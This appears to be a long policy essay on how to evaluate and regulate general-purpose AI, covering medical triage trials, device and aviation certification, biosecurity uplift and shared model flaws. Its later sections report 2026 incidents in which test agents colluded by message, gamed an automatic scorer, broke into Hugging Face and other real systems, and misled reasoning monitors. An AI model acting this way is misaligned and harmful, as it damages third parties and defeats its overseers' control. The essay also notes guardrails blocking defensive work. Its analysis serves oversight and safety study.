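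A guard for a general-purpose model lacks such facts. When someone asks the model to rewrite an essay, the guard cannot distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. A teaching application can include checks for cheating because its makers know that the users are students. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards cannot provide assurance for a general-purpose tool. They recommend that model developers instead supply programming interfaces that let integrators add protections suited to their own setting. They also point out that a tool with many applications ought to have stronger assurance than any single application, because it faces more demands, yet its assurance is harder to produce.

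### What an evaluation loses without a task

Wang and colleagues argue that without a defined task, an evaluation has no clear target or proper scope and is not reproducible. The lack of a target is a more basic problem than a shortage of good tests. Relins and Birks (2026) study policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. An older AI system used in policing might estimate whether two photographs show the same face, and an assessor can count its errors because each answer is right or wrong. A police force can also ask a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and the summary could still mislead a detective by leaving out one detail. Whether the omission matters depends on the investigation. Software can be tested automatically, but Relins and Birks cite work from 2025 in which code that passed such tests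 was frequently still unfit for use.

Unfair treatment poses the same difficulty. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, discusses speech recognition, which consistently makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator can measure that gap in the model. If a court uses the model for its transcripts, the mistakes may enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case, but the evaluator's measurement does not show how often this happens.

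Wang and colleagues conclude that laws requiring developers to test models before release may lead them to look for harm in the wrong place. They criticise California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. They argue that nobody can judge this from the model alone, because the harm also depends on how people use it, how integrators set it up and how organisations act on its output.

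### A trial with the public

The best direct evidence for these arguments comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

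The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups could each chat with a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

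When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the people who used the models at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success, and about equally well at choosing an action.

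Performance fell more on naming conditions than on choosing an action. The choice of action matters more to a triage service, and the models did not do very well at it even alone. The transcripts show where some of the knowledge was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
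|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the models' responses included a relevant condition less often because users gave too little information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct. Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe, and they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

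Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions, in the style of medical licensing exams, about the medical conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its human users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores. An assessor who relied on either test would have badly overestimated how well the models helped people identify what might be wrong.

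However, the participants were reading about someone else's symptoms for £2.25, and a person in real pain might try harder, or might panic. The models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and they consider it unclear whether later improvements will help real users or merely widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what people get from it.

The most capable models now rival or exceed physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). But a lack of medical knowledge did not cause the failure in the trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) observes that benchmarks present cases that someone has already described, so they skip the stage where a doctor draws out the symptoms with questions. Much of diagnosis depends on that stage. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients,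 doctors reached the ultimately accepted diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

Tests of newer models on written prompts do not show how well a current model gets a worried person to mention symptoms they left out. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes rated cases as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on exam-style prompts and on messages written as a patient might write them, and found that the measured failures depended partly on the format. A developer could train a model to ask better questions, which would help every medical application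 that used it, but someone would still have to test the model with people to find out whether the training worked.

### What model evidence can still do

Testing the model is still useful because a bad result can rule out a use, even though a good result is not enough to approve one. In the triage example, a model that erred on 20% of questions would mishandle 100 emergencies a day, and the clinician would still miss 10 of them. The service's maker could reject that model without running a trial.

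Testing the model can also reveal faults that many products share. Relins and Birks have doubts about measurement, but they still take the model as their unit of analysis because traits such as learned bias and fluent but unreliable explanations carry over into every system built on it. A specialised tool sold to the police may have the same weaknesses as the public chatbot that shares its model. It would be wasteful for each integrator to look for these weaknesses separately, and some integrators would not look for them at all.

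Many uses have no integrator to state them, which is a harder problem for the application school. The trial tested general-purpose models, none of them sold as a triage service. Surveys that Bean and colleagues cite suggest that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. If regulators acted only when a company declared a medical purpose, they would miss most of these conversations. Bean and colleagues chose a use themselves and tested the models in it. A regulator could do the same for the most common or most dangerous uses of a general chatbot.

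Most researchers who stress context want evidence about both the model and its specific application. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case that combines the two. Raman and colleagues propose that companies supplying models disclose their customers and study how their development choices affect fairness, and that companies deploying the models test for unfair treatment among actual users.

Wang and colleagues are stricter about the law, which they think should normally target uses and consequences. They would allow a rule aimed at a model's technical properties only if it met three conditions:

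1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself or the way it is configured.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They model the first condition on nuclear safety, because a meltdown is too severe and irreversible for regulators to wait and punish it afterwards. For the second, they suggest requiring image generators to filter out fake intimate pictures of real people, a well-documented harm that anyone can cause cheaply and immediately. They also consider engineered pandemics a possible candidate, since a general-purpose model might help non-experts make biological weapons or experts find deadlier pathogens.

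The second condition is hard to apply to that last case. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be plausible and based on evidence, but they also say it is nearly impossible to assign probabilities to catastrophic harms, because there is little or no historical data. Depending on how strictly regulators apply the condition, they could use it to block almost any rule about catastrophic risk or to justify almost anything.

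They also warn that companies can avoid rules based on technical properties. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. Thresholds for training compute could similarly miss a misinformation bot trained with little computing power and cover a harmless climate model trained with a lot. A rule that named the dangerous ability would be harder to avoid, if someone could test for that ability.

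## How do regulators approve a specific product with AI inside?

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft already deal with products that contain machine learning. In both fields, the maker must first state what the product is for. This is straightforward for software that does one job, but a language model will readily do jobs its supplier never listed.

### How intended use makes software a medical device

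Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, so the same code may or may not be a device. A program that finds dark spots in photographs is a device if a company sells it for spotting skin cancer, but not if the company sells it for sorting fruit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can look beyond the company's stated purpose and infer the intended use from advertising, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

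The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar concept, intended purpose, which depends on what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) applies this concept to health apps built on language models.

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that advises patients does not qualify, because patients are not in a position to check the reasoning.

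### What the maker submits

The evidence regulators require depends on the device's risk. In the US, the maker of a moderate-risk device usually shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. In the EU, the manufacturer compiles a technical file that includes a clinical evaluation and a risk analysis. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a government, must examine the file before the product can carry the CE mark.

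The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, an eye-screening product, is an example of the process at its best. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, without a clinician interpreting the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA, it correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those who did not.

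The software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another screening in a year. Having only two possible answers makes its mistakes easy to count. The authorisation also specifies which camera to use and which patients to screen, excluding pregnant women and people with certain existing eye problems. These limits match the trial, just as an engine's ratings match its tests.

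### Devices built on language models

Few language models have been through this process. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the FDA had authorised none as a device for clinical decision support. In Europe, a German company obtained a CE mark in 2025 for Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from a database of medical literature. The product is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class.

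The FDA has also cleared products built on broad models other than chatbots. In 2025 it cleared software from Aidoc that flags possible rib fractures on scans. The software uses a model that Aidoc trained to support many imaging tasks. The clearance covered only the rib fracture product, so it did not allow Aidoc to market the same model for finding strokes.

A product that accepts free text is harder to confine to its intended use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines a hypothetical lung cancer tool. A general practitioner uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes, then asks the model whether to refer the patient. The maker specifies that the tool is for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer, and excludes emergency care.

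EU device law expects the maker to define a product's use first, then estimate the risks, control them and monitor the results. Suppose a maker intends its AI tool for questions about lung cancer, but a doctor reasonably asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it responds by comparing several lung diseases. The tool is now doing a job that the maker's risk analysis did not cover. Because the use in this example changes with each prompt, the maker has no stable definition on which to base the later steps.

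Attempts to control the risks can also create new ones. Onitiu and colleagues imagine a case where the maker trains the model further to make its answers more accurate, but it starts inventing symptoms that are not in the patient's notes. They propose that makers first study who will use the tool, what new hazards the training introduces and which other uses are likely, and then write an intended use that accounts for all of this.

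A simpler remedy would be to remove the text box. If the doctor could only upload an X-ray and receive one of three fixed answers, the tool would be about as easy to assess as the eye screener. But doctors could no longer ask follow-up questions or paste in an unusual history, so the maker would lose much of the reason for using a language model.

### When a general chatbot does a device's job

Weissman and colleagues tested whether a written restriction can stop a general-purpose model from functioning as a medical device. They simulated a clinician asking GPT-4 and Llama 3 for help in scenarios that included preventive care, where there is time to think, and medical emergencies. They gave the models the FDA's criteria for telling device functions from exempt decision support and instructed them to provide only exempt support.

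Both models complied with their instructions on preventive care. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, for instance because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* likewise describes the models giving this kind of support even when told not to.

The result depends partly on how the FDA defines a device function. Its guidance at the time counted urgent advice as one because a clinician in a hurry cannot check the reasoning. The study also measured what kind of advice the models gave, not whether it harmed anyone, and both models are now old. Even so, the study is good evidence that a prompt instruction is a poor substitute for a technical limit.

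A chatbot that gives device-like answers is not automatically a medical device, because its legal status depends on what its maker intends it to do. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does so. The authorised eye screener therefore had to pass a clinical trial for one disease, while a chatbot that will discuss any disease can reach far more people without a trial.

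The hardest case is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use does include diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated device. Their argument is stronger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot because OpenAI designed and named this feature for health. For a general chatbot, regulators would have to decide how much predictable medical use is enough to make it a medical device. If any amount were enough, the rule could also cover search engines and medical textbooks.

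Aviation has less trouble with this because its regulators also oversee the users. An airline that exceeds an engine's limits can lose its permission to fly. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain don't need a license, so a disclaimer doesn't bind them.

### How aviation bounds a learned function

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

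In aviation, conventional assurance traces each piece of software back to a written requirement. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from its training data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) therefore asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely "within its declared operational domain". Its suggested questions for applicants include what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence and what it should not be used for.

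Consider a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. (EASA has worked on a certification project for an AI-based traffic detection system, which CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported could be certified early in 2026.) The developer might declare that the system works in daylight, above a certain height, in visibility of at least five kilometres and for aircraft within a given range of sizes. The developer then has to:

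1. collect images that represent all of those conditions, including rare combinations such as a small aircraft against low sun
2. train the network and test it on images that it has not seen
3. show that performance holds up when the images are noisy or slightly unusual
4. check the network again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware
5. monitor its performance in service

The declared domain partly replaces the written requirements used for ordinary software. It has to be precise, because an assessor cannot judge whether the data are complete without knowing what they should cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)*, from the German Aerospace Center, gives developers a method for defining these domains because EASA had provided no further guidance.

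The first proposal mostly excludes general-purpose models. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA left generative AI for a later extension. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper, which explores possible future rules. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human may be absent.

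*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that this draft covers language models and leaves some room for off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how serious the consequences of a failure may be. The draft excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, on the grounds that nobody can currently certify it. So a developer might be able to use a general-purpose model for a minor, well-defined function, but could not ask EASA to approve the model for any use a crew might want.

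Such models could also enter aviation as office tools. EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could have a language model draft a compliance report and then check every line against the design data. If people rely on the draft without checking it, EASA would expect the tool to be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The rule is sensible, but an authority may struggle to tell when the checking has become a formality.

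The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA can fit learned AI into its existing approach of approving a fixed design, and it plans to proceed incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not include a separate approval route for general-purpose models.

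### A certificate for an emergency brake

None of these rules sets an acceptable failure rate for learned functions in general. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that would require one. They illustrate it with a car's automatic emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, but they did not test a real system.

In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers can advise on δ, but they cannot derive it from the design.

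For the brake, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation. They consider three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise as the sensor ages. The authority divides the permitted risk among them with the formula

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is how often the car meets disturbance i. If glare affected a tenth of driving hours and nothing else caused failures, the system could fail in glare at a rate of up to 10⁻⁸ and still meet the target.

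The maker carries out the second stage with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. The maker starts with images in which the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian, generates many randomly disturbed copies of each image, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the maker uses the tail of the curve to estimate how often the network would be fooled. The maker then averages the estimates across images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no greater than δ.

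The maker does not have to reveal how the network works, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. That makes the certificate easier to check than documents about the maker's procedures. But the numbers have serious problems.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For 99% confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, the required number of images is

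n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to run the number of tests that Hoeffding's bound requires. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative. A simpler pass-or-fail test would need about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure, which is more practical but still requires an enormous variety of realistic images.

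The test result also has to be converted, because the target is a rate per hour and the test estimates a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one misread image may not stop the car from braking, so someone has to specify how errors on images add up to a failure to brake. Because the test starts with images that the network got right, it does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in clear conditions. A regulator would need a separate test for those.

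Some evidence suggests that RoMA works on a smaller scale. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But this accuracy does not show that RoMA can estimate the probability of an event as rare as one in a billion.

The maker must recertify the system after any material update or change in operating conditions, by drawing new samples and testing them against the same δ and ε. The certificate does not cover how the network behaves outside the certified range, such as in extreme weather, so an onboard monitor should detect when the car meets such conditions and switch to a fallback like a cautious stop.

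Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the problems that their scheme leaves open. One technical reason is that when researchers introduced random typos into text for language models, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after transformation. The formal guarantee does not hold without a bell curve, although the estimate was still close in one exhaustive check (94.44%, against a true value of 94.61%). Substituting words with similar meanings instead usually restores the guarantee, but it certifies the model against a different disturbance from the one users actually produce.

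The scheme also assumes that disturbances are random, like glare and scratches, so it does not cover deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. An authority would have to define what counts as a failure. For the brake, it is failing to recognise a pedestrian, but a general-purpose model has no single failure that the authority could attach a number to.

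## Which hazards come with the model whatever it is used for?

Reviewing a specific AI application depends on a company that states the intended use, submits evidence and waits for a decision, as the maker of the IDx-DR eye screener did. A general-purpose model could also cause harm without any company seeking review. A criminal may use the model without telling anyone the purpose. Someone may run a copy of the weights that the developer no longer controls. The developer's own tests may do damage before any product is on sale. Even if every company submits its product for review, reviewers who each look at one product can miss a flaw that all the products share.

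### Misuse that nobody declares

Regulators could review every declared use of a model and still miss its use in cyberattacks, because attackers don't declare their plans. For example, someone could open a poorly guarded homework app and ask for help breaking into a hospital's network.

McDermid and colleagues are right that an ability is not a hazard by itself. The hazard is that someone who wants to do harm can use a model that has the ability. An assessor can examine the ability once, in the model itself, without guessing who that person will be or which product they will use.

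The danger of a model's ability depends on how much it adds to what people can do without the model. People could already learn a good deal about microbiology and hacking from search engines, textbooks and older models, so critics of model-level rules ask how much more likely a new model makes harm. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people who attempt a dangerous task would succeed with the internet alone, and 14 would succeed with a model as well. The added risk is 4 in 1,000. A test that gave everyone the model and attributed all 14 successes to it would overstate the model's contribution by a factor of 3.5.

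A baseline that includes earlier models rises with every release. Five releases that each raise the success rate by a fifth will together multiply it by about 2.5, but none will look alarming compared with the one before. A regulator who cares about the total increase needs a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent trial, which used that baseline. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally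 block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

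The result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish, compared with 12% of the others. But because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the steps as separate exercises.

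The models in the trial are now well out of date. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models that had a researcher on the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives a more specific reason for caution. It examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. In the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor practical skill was the main obstacle. However, the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for people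 with a workable plan was therefore as high as 12 in 29 (41%), compared with 12 in 56 (21%) on the original count.

Much of the failure had happened at the planning stage, where models can help most, and the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, also describes evidence that models help with work done entirely on a computer. In one study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

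So the trial is weak evidence that today's models give novices little help, but better evidence that a model's exam scores overstate how much it helps people, as Bean and colleagues also found with patients.

### A plan is not an attack

Even a model that greatly improves attackers' planning may not cause much harm, because an attacker with a good plan still needs materials, access to equipment and a target with weak defences. If 5% of plans would work and one planner in 100 can get the materials, one planner in 2,000 would succeed. A model that doubled the share of plans that would work would raise that to one in 1,000. A government could bring it back down by halving access to the materials, without any change to the model.

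Lack of skill is probably the least reliable of these barriers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so security specialists should not count on inexperience to stop people. Even if they are right, controls on materials remain a barrier. Cyberattacks offer less to control, because the attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection, so most of the protection has to come from the target's own defences.

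### Weights that nobody can recall

Published or stolen weights come without the protections of the deployed service. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain, but the new holder can often train them away. A regulator can still review companies that openly sell products built on the weights, but it has no practical way to review a copy on a private machine.

OpenAI's response to the break-in described below shows how much control a developer has while it alone holds the weights. Within about a week of discovering what its research model had done, OpenAI shut the model down, locked away its weights and stopped training the models derived from it. It could not have done any of this if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

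According to METR, a company that only rents out access to a model can release it, run a long trial afterwards and tighten the protections if the results are bad. This approach fails when the company cannot take the release back, as with published weights. An assessor therefore has to finish testing such a model before publication, and has to test it without its filters, since some people will run it that way.

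Published weights also have defensive uses. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, first turned to Anthropic's models for help while fighting off the intrusion. The models' safety guardrails blocked a large part of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context, because a victim studying malicious code sends a model much the same text as the attacker would. The added-risk argument also applies here, since publishing a second model with the same dangerous ability adds less risk than publishing the first.

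### One flaw in thousands of products

In safety engineering, a common cause failure is a single fault that makes several parts fail together when the design relied on them failing separately. A hospital might buy an AI triage assistant and a second AI product from another company to check the first one's rankings. If each product misses 1% of emergencies and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same emergency in one case out of 10,000.

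Now suppose that both companies built on the same model and that a tenth of each product's misses come from a flaw in it, such as a poor grasp of how older women describe heart attacks. The chance that both products miss an emergency becomes

P(both miss) ≈ (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about 11 cases in 10,000, eleven times as many as the hospital expected. Yet both products could pass an honest review, because each reviewer would measure a miss rate of 1%. Only someone who knows which model each product contains and tests both products on the same cases could see the overlap in their misses.

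A shared flaw can also affect many products at once. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals, every product that relies on those refusals, from the story app to the coding agent, becomes vulnerable the same day.

People who favour reviewing applications reasonably reply that the harm still differs between products and that an integrator can guard against a flaw it knows about. But for integrators to find out, someone has to look for shared flaws and someone has to tell every integrator, much as aviation regulators tell every operator of an engine type when one blade cracks. A register of which products use which model, with a duty on the developer to report faults, would meet much of this need even if nobody certified the model.

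### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks step by step, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its products to see the models' full ability.

The isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, through an internal system that OpenAI provided for downloading software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents entered its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

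OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents unsolvable test tasks, and those agents started looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway.

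OpenAI had several warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In late June, an alert led staff to the tests, and they advised that there was no need to stop testing. In early July, agents overloaded the download system, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

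Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases, the earliest from January 2026. It disclosed three in July and the fourth in September. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

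The Hugging Face break-in did limited immediate damage, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

An application review could not have caught any of this because there was no application. A certificate required only on release would not have helped much either, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor would have had to examine how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which is close to the audit of the whole organisation that Brundage and colleagues propose. The law on such tests is unsettled. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts them as research. California investigated the break-in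 and then, as the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, sued OpenAI over it.

### Was it the model or the containment?

A test environment is itself a context, with an operator, a network and a set of instructions. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the OpenAI incident mainly as a containment failure of a kind that established security practice addresses. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it implies that the agents' autonomy was the cause and hides the conditions that OpenAI set. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it.

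The independent investigation cannot settle how much containment was to blame. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the safeguards.

The developers' own experiments are more useful here because they changed one thing and held others roughly constant. OpenAI ran a similar test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer, which strongly supports the people who stress context. Anthropic instead ran different models through the same simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, so the difference in results came from the models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so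 in roughly 30%.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, though it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

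Isolation will not always be available, because many useful agents need internet access to do their jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

### O'Keefe's reply

In their original essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Cullen O'Keefe's reply accepts much of the essay but rejects its general conclusion. O'Keefe would put some protections in the model and others around it. He says that deciding which go where takes skill, and that a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful.

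Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since written about the 2026 incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They present their position as a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis.

The break-ins give O'Keefe's fairly general claim some numbers.

| Protection | Where it sits | What the developer found |
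|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | The model | Severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5 |
| ChatGPT's usual instructions and software | The deployed service | Attacks on infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer |
| Filters against cyberattacks | The deployed service | They would have blocked the three Anthropic cases that the company studied in depth |
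| Isolation from the internet | The test environment | Anthropic believes that it would have prevented all four of its cases |

The protections around the model look stronger in this table than those trained into it, although the figures come from different tests at different companies. They are also the most likely to be missing when they matter, because a thief does not copy the filters along with the weights, and evaluators remove them deliberately. That leaves only the developer's training, which offers little protection if the rate of severely harmful actions is 30%.

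The layers are also not fully independent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitors too. This is a common-cause failure within a single system, and an assessor who counted the model's judgement and the monitors as two separate protections would have overestimated the system's safety.

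## How much can tests of a model establish?

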